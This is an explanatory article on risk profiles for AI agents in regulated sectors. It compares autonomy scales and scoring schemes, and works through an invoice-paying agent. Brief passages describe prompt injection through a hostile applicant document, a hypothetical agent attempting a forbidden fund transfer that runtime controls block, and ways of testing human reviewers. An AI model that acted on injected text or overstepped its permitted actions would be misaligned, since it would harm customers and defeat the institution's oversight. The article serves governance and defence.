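# Risk Profiles for AI Agents in Medicine, Finance and Critical Infrastructure

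## What is an AI agent's risk profile, and why do regulated sectors need one?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that uses tools to work on a task over several steps. Depending on its tools, it might query a database, edit a file, send a message or release a payment. A risk profile is a structured statement of what one agent, as run by one organisation, may do and under which conditions, what harm it could cause, which controls surround it, and what evidence supports these claims. Risk profiles matter most where mistakes can do serious harm and outsiders have a right to ask questions, as in banking, medicine, and infrastructure such as power and water.

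Risk profiles have no common form yet. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for finance, based on an agent's autonomy, operating conditions, permitted actions and controls. The paper is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, and its lead author was once acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. According to the paper, banks, vendors and regulators each use their own vocabulary, and anyone who relies on an agent depends on the deploying firm's own description of it.

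### From a question to a changed record

A chatbot answers text with text, and a person does whatever comes next. Suppose a doctor asks an AI system to check a patient's latest kidney results and add a follow-up note to the record. A chatbot with no access to the record could explain which results matter, or draft a note from figures the doctor pastes in. An agent can look up the results, write the note and add it to the record itself.

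*PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in an electronic health record environment, describes the loop that makes this possible. The software around the model sends it standing instructions, the task and the message history. The model returns either plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. For the doctor's request, the first tool call would be a search for the patient's laboratory results. The software runs the search on the record server, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The model now has the kidney values and returns a second tool call, to write the note. The software runs that call too and sends the model a confirmation. The loop ends when the model returns plain text with no tool call.

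The doctor sees a short reply, much like a chatbot's. But there is now a note that the next clinician may act on. (In the benchmark the agent writes to files on disk; in a live hospital the note could go into the chart.)

The harness is the software around the model. It passes inputs to the model, carries out tool calls and applies limits, and small choices in its design affect what the agent does. The *PhysicianBench* harness cuts any tool result longer than 10,000 characters and adds a notice of the cut, so a model could act on only part of a long record. It also returns errors to the model as messages, so a failed call need not end the task. *PhysicianBench* uses its own plain harness instead of a commercial agent kit so that differences in score would reflect the models alone.

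Some chatbots are becoming agents. The Singapore bank DBS has a customer chatbot that answers questions about cards, refunds and remittances. The bank plans to let it block or replace cards too, starting in the fourth quarter of 2026.

An agent needs credentials to reach a record server or a card system. These are the keys, passwords or machine accounts that the receiving system uses to recognise a caller and its permissions. Least privilege, the rule that a caller gets only the permissions its task requires, is awkward to apply to agents. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The available identity-management systems had no procedure for fitting an account to one agent's narrow task, so by default the agents got production accounts with far wider permissions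 than any task needed. Access reviewers then found permissions that no job role justified, which is an adverse audit finding even if nobody ever attacks the system.

An audit trail is a record of what an agent read, what it did and on whose authority, complete enough for someone else to reconstruct a decision later. Ordinary logs can be too incomplete for this. In the same credit deployment, logs of tool calls existed, but nobody could trace the calls to the cases they had helped to decide.

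The level of human oversight also matters. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene but does not approve each action. A software setting cannot show which of these an organisation really has, because a reviewer may accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would classify such a deployment by the greater autonomy it has in practice. To detect this, they suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal into the queue, with its effect blocked, to see whether anyone catches it.

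### Why the deployment is the thing to assess

A deployment is one agent as an organisation runs it. Hsu and colleagues identify it by its model and version, harness and settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force. In their central example, an agent in a sealed test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. The vendor can document the product's capabilities, but only the organisation's configuration determines what its copy can access.

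Stripe's *Minions*, an engineering post in two parts, describes coding agents that run with full permissions, no confirmation prompts and no supervising human. This is less reckless than it sounds for a payments company, because each agent works on a replaceable development machine in a test environment, with no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary network connections. A separate control framework stops the agent from using its tools destructively, and a person reviews the code before it joins the main codebase. If the same model and harness had a production login, most of the argument for skipping the prompts would no longer hold. An assessment that ignored the agent's surroundings would therefore overstate the risk of the current arrangement and understate the risk of one with production access.

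A deployment can also change without anyone modifying the agent. Stripe keeps nearly 500 tools on a central server, and a tool added there becomes available at once to hundreds of agents, although the company configures each agent to request only a subset. A vendor's model update can have a similar effect. The description therefore needs a date.

A practical objection to profiling every agent is that a large firm may have thousands, many of them built by staff in an afternoon, and cannot examine each one from scratch. Hsu and colleagues accept this in part. They would let a shared platform have its own risk profile, which sets a limit on what any agent built there can do and is inherited by individual agents. This saves work but concentrates risk, because a flaw in the platform's controls would undermine every profile that relies on them.

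### Agents already in use

Hsu and colleagues cite three firms to show that finance has moved beyond experiments. The figures match their original sources, but they measure different things.

BNY, a US bank with more than $57.8 trillion of assets in custody or administration, has 20,000 employees building agents and more than 125 live uses of AI, according to a customer case study by OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to the bank. BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page repeats these figures. The 20,000 are people building agents, so the number of agents in use could be much lower or higher, and the 125 covers AI tools generally. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward — And It's Working* gives a later count of more than 160 AI solutions in production. According to the case study, BNY also runs what it calls "digital employees", agents with their own identities and access controls.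 Their work includes validating payment instructions, which makes them more important for assessing risk than any of these totals.

At DBS, AI agents draft the credit memos on which the bank bases its corporate loan decisions. The bank announced on 19 August 2026 that it had extended the system to about 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers after a pilot with 150 users, according to The Asian Banker. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that specialised agents complete more than 70 tasks, using annual reports, industry research and internal records. The credit manager still makes the final decision. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, explained this caution in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. As an illustration, he described agents' capabilities as advancing five times as fast as the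 means of governing them. The bank also keeps agents that staff build for themselves away from production systems.

The most concrete figure comes from Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents wrote and people reviewed. The earlier part of Stripe's *Minions* put the figure at over a thousand.

Hospitals are at an earlier stage of the same shift. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant built into the record system of a European university hospital. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months, mostly to find information or get help with documentation. The assistant is closer to a chatbot with access to patient records than to an agent that changes them. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has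 chosen a system closer to a full agent, which reads materials, runs calculations and produces files inside the hospital's closed network. It still works on exported files, and connecting it to the patient record is future work, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Even with these limits, neither system should be considered harmless. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) notes that agents connected to health records may influence clinical decisions even when they place no orders.

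*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that power companies use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on forecasting, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. These uses are advisory, unlike an agent that opens a circuit breaker. Even so, an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Without such an audit trail, a utility would be unwise to give the system more authority.

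### "Regulated" and "safety-critical"

A sector is regulated when the law places specific duties on the organisations in it and gives an authority the power to check on them and penalise failures. For an agent, this mostly changes the burden of proof. US credit law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it used. If an agent contributed to the decision, the lender must be able to recover those factors afterwards, and Guda and colleagues found that no agent framework in their deployment produced a sufficient record on its own. Internal audit also found a failure in that deployment that no attacker had caused. An outdated policy had stayed in the store from which the agents retrieved their rules, and it put customers through checks they no longer needed. Regulators have not necessarily written rules for agents in particular. In April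 2026, for example, the US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk.

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The term fits individual functions better than whole sectors. The controller that doses chlorine at a water plant is safety-critical, while the same company's billing software usually isn't. An audit trail helps investigators after an accident but can't undo the harm, so engineers put much of their effort into limiting harm in advance, for instance by designing a safe state that the system enters when something fails. A safe state can be hard to find. A bank can often hold a doubtful payment until morning, but a hospital can't simply switch off a ventilator because its controller has met an error.

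A consumer loan decision is heavily regulated but not safety-critical, while a hospital medication order is both, so their risk profiles have to establish different things. The lender needs to show how the agent contributed to the decision and that the stated reasons were the real ones. The hospital needs the same kind of record, but it also needs good grounds, before the agent starts work, for believing that a wrong dose will not reach the patient.

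### The work that a profile joins

A profile draws on risk analysis, threat modelling, compliance mapping and runtime enforcement, which have developed separately, at least in finance. Guda and colleagues complain that academic work on attacks mostly leaves out legal duties, while practical compliance guides list the necessary controls without a model of how an agent can fail.

Risk analysis covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and objects that almost all of them only name risks. Its worked example uses published test results on how often an early version of GPT-4 leaked email addresses. The model leaked them in 0% of trials when it had seen no example of such a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The model is long out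 of date, but the results show that a risk figure means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

A threat model describes who or what could make the system fail, by which route and with what result. One route is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as instructions. Compliance mapping links each legal duty to a requirement on the agent, a control that meets it, and a record that shows the duty was met. The credit deployment shows why these two belong together. A malicious value hidden in an applicant's document might alter the outcome of an identity check. The operator of an ordinary chatbot would have a security incident to contain, but a lender may also have already sent a rejection letter with inaccurate reasons, which is a separate legal breach. Working alone, a security team could easily overlook the letter, as could a compliance team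 the document.

Runtime enforcement means checking each proposed action against the rules before it takes effect. Hsu and colleagues imagine a bank that uses an agent to handle payment exceptions, which are transfers that fail to go through normally. The bank allows the agent to read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but not to move funds or contact customers. If the agent attempts a transfer anyway, the control software blocks the call and logs the attempt. If the vendor ships a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again. The bank needs the software to enforce the profile's limits, and it needs the profile so that outside parties can inspect them.

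## Why is a single level of autonomy or authority not enough?

An agent's autonomy level predicts harm poorly, because harm also depends on what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse it. The level ranks how much the agent does without a person directing or approving it. Engineers have used such scales, which describe how people and machines divide a task, for nearly fifty years. Giving each agent a level and applying stricter controls at higher levels would be much easier than writing risk profiles, but the controls would not account for the other two factors.

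### What the scales measure

The first well-known scale came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles with different degrees of automation. The scale's ten levels range from a human operator who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. They measure how much of the decision the computer has taken over, regardless of the vehicle's task, so a computer that takes photographs and one that cuts a cable could be at the same level.

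The best-known successor, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by the roles of the driver and the system. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in routine conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails.

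SAE International attaches several warnings to these numbers. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and a system that falls short of a level is not therefore unsafe. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the one who must take over. (Hsu and colleagues, who adapted these levels for finance, go by actual behaviour instead.)

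A car's level also gives little information about where it drives. SAE International treats the system's role and its operating conditions as independent, and merged them into one scale only for simplicity. Describing a system therefore requires both its level and its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather must handle much harder conditions, despite its lower level.

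For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank the role that is left to the user:

- **L1, operator:** the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** the user only clears obstacles or signs off on consequential actions.
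- **L5, observer:** the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent, one set of tools and one request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At L1 the user does the research and asks the agent for summaries along the way. At L3 the agent drafts a plan, revises it on request and asks which literature to explore further. At L5 it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. Because the model and tools stay the same, the example supports their argument that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

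Other scales mix skill with supervision. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels so that the lowest level covers a system that can do a single automated task, and the highest covers a system that can do every task without oversight or control. A higher level could therefore mean more skill, less supervision or both, and an agent that does one narrow job entirely unsupervised has no obvious place on the scale.

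Measuring autonomy separately is also hard. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. But an agent that lacks the skill to finish and an agent built to wait for permission could both fail the first round. An evaluator could tell them apart only by reading the record of what the user did.

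### Two agents, ranked in opposite orders

Hsu and colleagues describe two agents that show why none of these ranks is enough to measure risk. One is fully autonomous but can only read. The other is an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. If we consider only their actions, the autonomous agent poses the lower risk.

Suppose an AI agent that can only read data goes through a bank's transactions overnight and lists unusual ones for staff. A mistake could waste an employee's morning or leave a fraud undetected until another check finds it. A second agent prepares wire transfers, but only when an employee asks, and the employee must approve each one before any money moves. If the account number is wrong and the employee misses it, though, the money leaves the bank, and Hsu and colleagues class the release of a wire as irreversible.

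*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for planning agent deployments, uses another scale, from 0 to 4, to rank how much independence an organisation has authorised. Applying its published definitions to the two agents gives these ranks.

| Scale | What it ranks | Overnight reader | Wire-transfer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role, L1 to L5 | L5 | L1 |
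| Hsu and colleagues | The agent's part in the task, and who takes over if it cannot continue, T0 to T4 | T0 | T1 or T2 |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Authorised independence, 0 to 4 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

The reader ranks highest on the user-role scale and the assistant lowest. The other two scales reverse this order because their definitions partly account for actions. For example, Hsu and colleagues' T0 covers agents that can only read or suggest, even if they run unattended all night.

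The tiers rank this pair correctly, but they can mislead elsewhere. A T3 agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, while a T4 agent works without approval and must put itself into a safe state if it fails. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. Feng and colleagues similarly concede that, on their own scale, an L5 agent that can earn revenue alone and an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do so carry similar risks.

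The comparison also depends on what data each agent can access. If the overnight reader has access to customers' full financial histories, a leak could do more damage than one mistaken wire transfer. Hsu and colleagues therefore record the sensitivity of the data next to the autonomy tier.

Technical sophistication is also a poor guide to risk. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier for a bank than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The advanced model might make subtler mistakes, but an employee has a chance to correct them before the draft is used.

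### The worst score and the average score

One way to improve on a single level is to score several properties and combine the results. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Liu, Saxena and Asthana score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Five concern how it acts: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions chain together, its authority to act and whether people can reverse the results. Four concern its reach: the systems it can access, how many people a failure would affect, whether it controls other agents and how data can leave it. The other three are its memory, the sensitivity of its data and the harm that could come from combining pieces of information.

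An agent is in the highest of three risk tiers if it scores 3 on any one property or is rated L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. This rule keeps a serious danger from being overlooked among many harmless properties.

It also groups very different agents together. An agent that only looks up patient records scores 3 for data sensitivity because the records are regulated, even if it scores 1 on everything else. An agent that prescribes drugs also scores 3 for data sensitivity, and it would score 3 for reversibility because a dose can't be undone once the patient has taken it. Both agents fall in the top tier, where the suggested controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

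The agent that reads medical records deserves attention because a leak can't be undone. But a hospital would mainly want to limit which records it can open and where it can send them. For the agent that prescribes, the hospital would also need checks on the dose, the patient's allergies and whether the order is for the right person. The tier the two agents share doesn't show this difference, but the twelve scores behind it do.

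The rule sorts agents only weakly. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. Only one, all 1s, leads to the low tier. Another 4,095 contain at least one 2 and no 3, and lead to the medium tier. The remaining 527,345, more than 99%, lead to the high tier. Real agents aren't spread evenly across the combinations. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four are high-risk, three are medium and none is low.

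ARC also averages the scores, and a cutoff of 1.5 is supposed to help separate low from medium risk. As the rule stands, the average cannot change the tier, because any average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

Two of the illustrations seem to be ranked in the wrong order. A decision-support agent that only advises people, but uses regulated data, is rated high-risk with an average of 1.42, while an agent that carries out purchases and payments is rated medium-risk with an average of 1.25. The payment agent's average depends on a score of 1 for authority to act, but the scoring guide reserves that score for "read-only or advisory" agents and assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. With that correction, the payment agent would join the adviser in the top tier, and the rule would again not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues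 acknowledge that scores depend on the person who assigns them, and this example suggests that the problem is serious.

They also anticipate the complaint that their rule is too strict. They note that Britain's National Health Service introduced software that listens to consultations despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with a large gain in clinical efficiency. But they argue that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This is a good argument for using the rule as a warning, but a hospital with forty agents in the top tier would still have to decide what to do about each one.

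Averages have the opposite weakness. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, a framework for assessing agents' individual actions, score each action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions. The framework weights the scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. When there is only one context to consider, the formula is:

score = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its risk score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

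In the sample thresholds, an action scoring below 30 gets automatic approval, one between 30 and 60 gets safeguards that depend on its risks, and one above 60 goes to a person.

An action might be scored on five equally weighted dimensions: consent, autonomy, reversibility, wider effects and privacy. If it is completely irreversible, it scores 1.0 on reversibility, but it might score only 0.1 on each of the other four. The average is then 0.28, or 28 out of 100, and under the sample thresholds the agent may go ahead without asking anyone. An action that scores 0.28 on all five dimensions also gets 28.

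Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this problem by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. The irreversible action scores 72 and the uniformly mild one scores 0. When the total is low but the unevenness is high, they recommend a targeted review of the outliers. An organisation can also add fixed rules that override the score, such as a block on high-value transfers. These safeguards restore information that the average removed, and they would probably catch the irreversible action, but only if the organisation uses them together with the thresholds.

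The choice of weights can also hide a danger. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to universal factors, 40% to the rules of the field and 10% to risks specific to the action. Even if all the action-specific risks were at their maximum, they would add only 10 points, a third of the score needed to leave the automatic-approval band.

### Capability and permission

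Another proposal keeps levels but gives each agent two, one for what it is able to do and one for what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework, which comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. The paper compares it to how companies treat employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first.

Capability runs from C1, a system that returns results when called, to C5, which could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"), with nicknames that describe the person's role. At A2 ("instructions on"), the agent only advises. At A3 ("eyes on"), it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or a way to reverse its actions. At A4 ("mind on"), people set goals and limits in advance and no longer supervise each step.

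Reviewers rate capability first, which sets an upper limit on permission. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. It can break a broad request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out, which makes it C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the platform. Staff can supervise the system because they can check its results against reliable data and reverse its repairs.

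The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can query databases and run calculations, which makes it C3, but it runs at A2 and only gives advice. Engineers often need tacit knowledge to interpret the reports, and they can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

Because the upper limit and the agent's permission are set separately, the limit may rise when a vendor releases a more capable model, but the permission stays the same until someone decides to change it. An organisation can also move an agent from A2 to A3, or back, without reassessing its capability.

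The upper limit is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues place a pattern-recognition model at C1 and allow C1 systems no more than A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it. Yet Hsu and colleagues give real-time card-fraud checks as their example of T4, their most autonomous tier. Such a model approves or declines payments within milliseconds and does not need to plan or reason about goals. This autonomy can be acceptable because the model acts only within preset rules, much as barriers protect the airport shuttle. Zheng and colleagues do say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of limits does not include this exception.

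Even two good ratings would not settle the most important question, which is whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on reversibility, the possible damage and the safeguards, and ExxonMobil's reviewers use an existing risk questionnaire to decide it. A3 could describe a coding agent whose changes are easy to reverse or a payment agent that needs approval for each transfer, so the organisation still has to specify which one it has.

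Cuneo and colleagues deal with this by making the level a summary of a longer document that lists the permitted and forbidden actions, the accounts and data in scope, the limits, and the conditions under which the agent must stop or ask for help. In their fictional example, a bank's assistant may look up account information without asking, but needs the customer's approval for every payment. The approval covers the exact payee, amount, currency and date, so changing any of them requires a new approval. The assistant would be at level 2, "act with approval", and they state that this level is not a measure of risk.

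### What coarse levels are still good for

Coarse levels are quick and easy to apply. At ExxonMobil, lawyers and risk staff join engineers in reviews, and Zheng and colleagues argue that people will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Familiar levels also help people communicate. SAE International says its own levels are "a useful short-hand" that saves time, and that they help in deciding which systems a law should cover.

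A single level also helps a firm take inventory of its agents. Before examining them more closely, a bank can ask whether each agent works alone and whether it can change anything. Saving effort is a weaker reason to stop at one level, though. The most basic profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is meant to be simple enough to produce for every agent in a firm. Software would compile it from existing documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner would check and sign it. If the firm already holds this information, it can list each agent's actions, data and controls separately with little extra effort.

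A rule like ARC's is reasonable for a first triage as long as a high tier means only that someone should take a closer look. A false alarm then takes up some of a reviewer's time, and the twelve separate scores can help reviewers decide which agents to examine first. Reviewers should be more cautious about relying on a medium or low tier. If one lenient score can put a payment agent in the medium tier, they should still check what the agent can do.

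An organisation can also use autonomy levels to set a minimum amount of testing. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents at higher autonomy levels. The paper presents this rule as a design choice and does not claim to have derived it from evidence. The rule makes sense as a starting point because more errors will take effect when fewer people check the work. But on a scale like Feng and colleagues', the rule alone would give the overnight reader more tests than the wire-transfer assistant. The organisation would need to add tests wherever an action is irreversible or the data is sensitive.

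In all these uses, someone can correct a misleading level at the next step. This safeguard is lost when the level determines whether an agent may release a payment or change a prescription. The organisation needs the full list of permitted actions and limits for that decision. If the list and the level conflict, Cuneo and colleagues follow the list.

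## What should a risk profile contain?

A risk profile should contain a claim about one deployment that a test could prove wrong, the limits of that claim, and the evidence for it. In the most detailed proposal so far, the draft Agent Reliability Profile for finance by Hsu and colleagues, the claim is always that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, in a stated domain, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The group behind the draft had already argued for such limits in MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In it, MLCommons objects to any single, unbounded claim that a system is "safe".

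In symbols, the scope of the claim is:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment, T its autonomy tier and O its operational design domain. A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the control envelope. The complete profile, P(D), adds the evidence (E), pass-or-fail conditions called floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and details of the issuer, subject and method (I).

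Each part of the scope can be wrong independently of the others. The tier is wrong if approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, and the domain is wrong if the agent keeps working after leaving it. The claim about permitted actions is wrong if the agent's credentials allow others. The control envelope is wrong if it lists a control that exists on paper but not in the running system.

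### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to pay the companies that supply its offices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent compares it with the purchase order, which shows what the insurer ordered, and the goods receipt, which shows what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. If the items, quantities and prices agree, the agent records the invoice in the ledger and prepares a payment. An accounts clerk sees the supplier, bank account and amount, and approves or rejects the payment. The agent can release the money only after the clerk approves it.

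The payment tool can send money only to bank accounts in the supplier register, which the agent can read but not edit. It rejects any payment above $20,000 and limits total payments to $100,000 a day.

Existing products differ in how much of this work they do. Microsoft describes a Payables Agent that helps staff process invoices by matching them with orders and receipts. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* describes an agent that takes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments. Either could be called an "accounts payable agent", so a profile has to be more specific.

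### Tier and domain

The draft has five autonomy tiers and a separate status for agents that nobody has properly described:

- T0: the agent can only read or suggest, and a person does the actual task.
- T1: the agent helps with single actions, and a person starts each one.
- T2: the agent carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect.
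- T3: the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.
- T4: the agent acts without approval at the time, software blocks anything outside its limits, and a failure leads to a tested safe state.
- U, "unprofiled": the limits, the fallback or the possible actions are unknown, so nobody can make a claim about reliability.

The insurer's agent is at T2. If the insurer couldn't list the agent's possible actions, its status would be U. The insurer would then have to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

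The operational design domain covers the use case, data, scope of operations, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases, from complaint handling to tax-loss harvesting. None clearly matches paying suppliers; the nearest are payment exceptions and procurement review. The list is deliberately open-ended, so the insurer can write its own entry, perhaps "invoices from registered domestic suppliers, with a purchase order".

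The agent should also detect when a task falls outside this domain. If an employee's travel expenses arrive in the same mailbox, it should stop and pass them to a person, even if it could work out how to pay them.

Other sectors would need different domains. According to the draft, its approach could work outside finance, but experts in each field would have to write the details, especially for this part of the profile. For example, replacing "customer" with "patient" would not give a hospital a useful domain for prescribing.

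### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes by how easily people can reverse them and how serious the consequences are. The last column applies the classes to the invoice agent.

| Class | Reversibility | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Yes: invoices, orders, receipts, supplier register |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Not applicable | Yes: three-way match |
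| A3 Draft for a person | Full | Yes: questions to suppliers, for a clerk to send |
| A4 Recommend or route | Full | Yes: suggest paying or holding an invoice |
| A5 Write internally | Reversible | Only notes on an invoice |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Partial | Yes: record a matched invoice in the ledger |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | No |
| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Partial | No |
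| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Yes, after approval |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | No |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | No |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifies risk | No |

The order only roughly follows reversibility. Blocking a card (A8) is easier to undo than sending a customer a message (A7), and the last two classes rank highest partly because they can extend an agent's capabilities.

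Reversibility also depends on the surrounding system. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which concerns insurance for agents, proposes default weights from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. A database entry with a rollback option gets 0.20 and a committed financial transaction gets 0.90. Organisations should override these defaults if backups or approval steps make a mistake easier to undo. If the insurer's payments wait in a queue until 4 p.m., a mistake the agent makes at noon is easy to correct and becomes irreversible only once the money has left.

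A separate list of prohibited actions is useful because it can be more precise than the classes, even though credentials that allow anything outside the permitted set already disprove the claim. In the draft's example, a coding agent may use class A5 only to open a pull request, and the prohibitions include merging code and accessing secrets. The insurer should likewise prohibit changes to suppliers' bank details, since these would otherwise be in the same class as a harmless note. The list also gives testers specific actions to try to get the agent to take.

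### Controls and modifiers

The control envelope has up to six layers, the last two of which apply only to some systems. Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls across the six layers.

- Model (9 controls): for example, the model writes out a plan before acting and flags irreversible steps.
- Tool (10): the payment limits and the agent's read-only access to the supplier register belong here.
- Harness (11): these controls include the clerk's approval, the log of tool calls and a tested off-switch.
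- Environment (9): a firm can separate test systems from live ones, restrict network access and keep a way to roll back changes.
- Inter-agent (8): where agents work together, limits on delegation and shared credentials help to stop one failure from spreading.
- Control plane (8): on a shared platform, a firm can register every tool and agent and review changes before release.

For each control it uses, the insurer records the settings and how it checked them. The draft doesn't require particular controls, leaving that choice to firms and their regulators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also avoids a fixed list, on the grounds that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. This is sensible, but it means an accurate profile can describe a weakly protected agent, so readers still have to judge whether the controls are good enough.

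Six modifiers accompany the tier: the sensitivity of the data, the reversibility of the agent's actions, the effect on customers and markets, the range of people affected, whether the agent has a fixed set of tools or can assemble one while running, and who is accountable for the model, harness and infrastructure as a whole. The invoice agent's modifiers would record that it handles suppliers' bank details and has a fixed set of tools.

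### The completed profile, and one new permission

Suppose the insurer later allows the agent's account to edit the supplier register, so that the agent can correct old addresses. The table gives the original profile and the effect of this change. All the details are invented.

| Field | Original profile | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and issuance | Versions of the model, harness and credentials; head of accounts payable as owner; dates and signatures | New credential version and signatures |
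| Autonomy tier | T2 | No change |
| Domain | Invoices from registered domestic suppliers, with a purchase order | Must also cover upkeep of supplier records |
| Permitted actions | A1–A4, A6, A9; A5 for notes only | A5 also covers address corrections |
| Prohibited actions | A7, A8, A10–A12; changes to bank details | Same list, but the credentials now allow a prohibited action |
| Control envelope | Clerk's approval, payment limits, read-only register, full log | Register no longer read-only |
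| Modifiers | Sensitive supplier data; 600 suppliers; fixed tools; payments reversible until 4 p.m. | Agent can now alter the sensitive data |
| Assurance | The insurer's own tests | Needs new tests |
| Floors | No payment without a match; no payment to an account that staff haven't verified | Second floor now in doubt |
| Results | No floor failures in 300 test cases | No longer support the claim |
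| Sources of each entry | System settings for limits and permissions; owner's statement for the clerk's duties | Written rule and actual credentials conflict |
| Out of scope | Foreign currency, staff expenses, invoices without an order | No change |
| Changes that invalidate the profile | New model, new type of action, loss of a critical control | Same list, but the loss of a control applies |
| Pointers to evidence | Digital fingerprints of settings, logs and test runs | New fingerprint for the settings |
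| Status and limitations | No open findings | Conflict over bank details |

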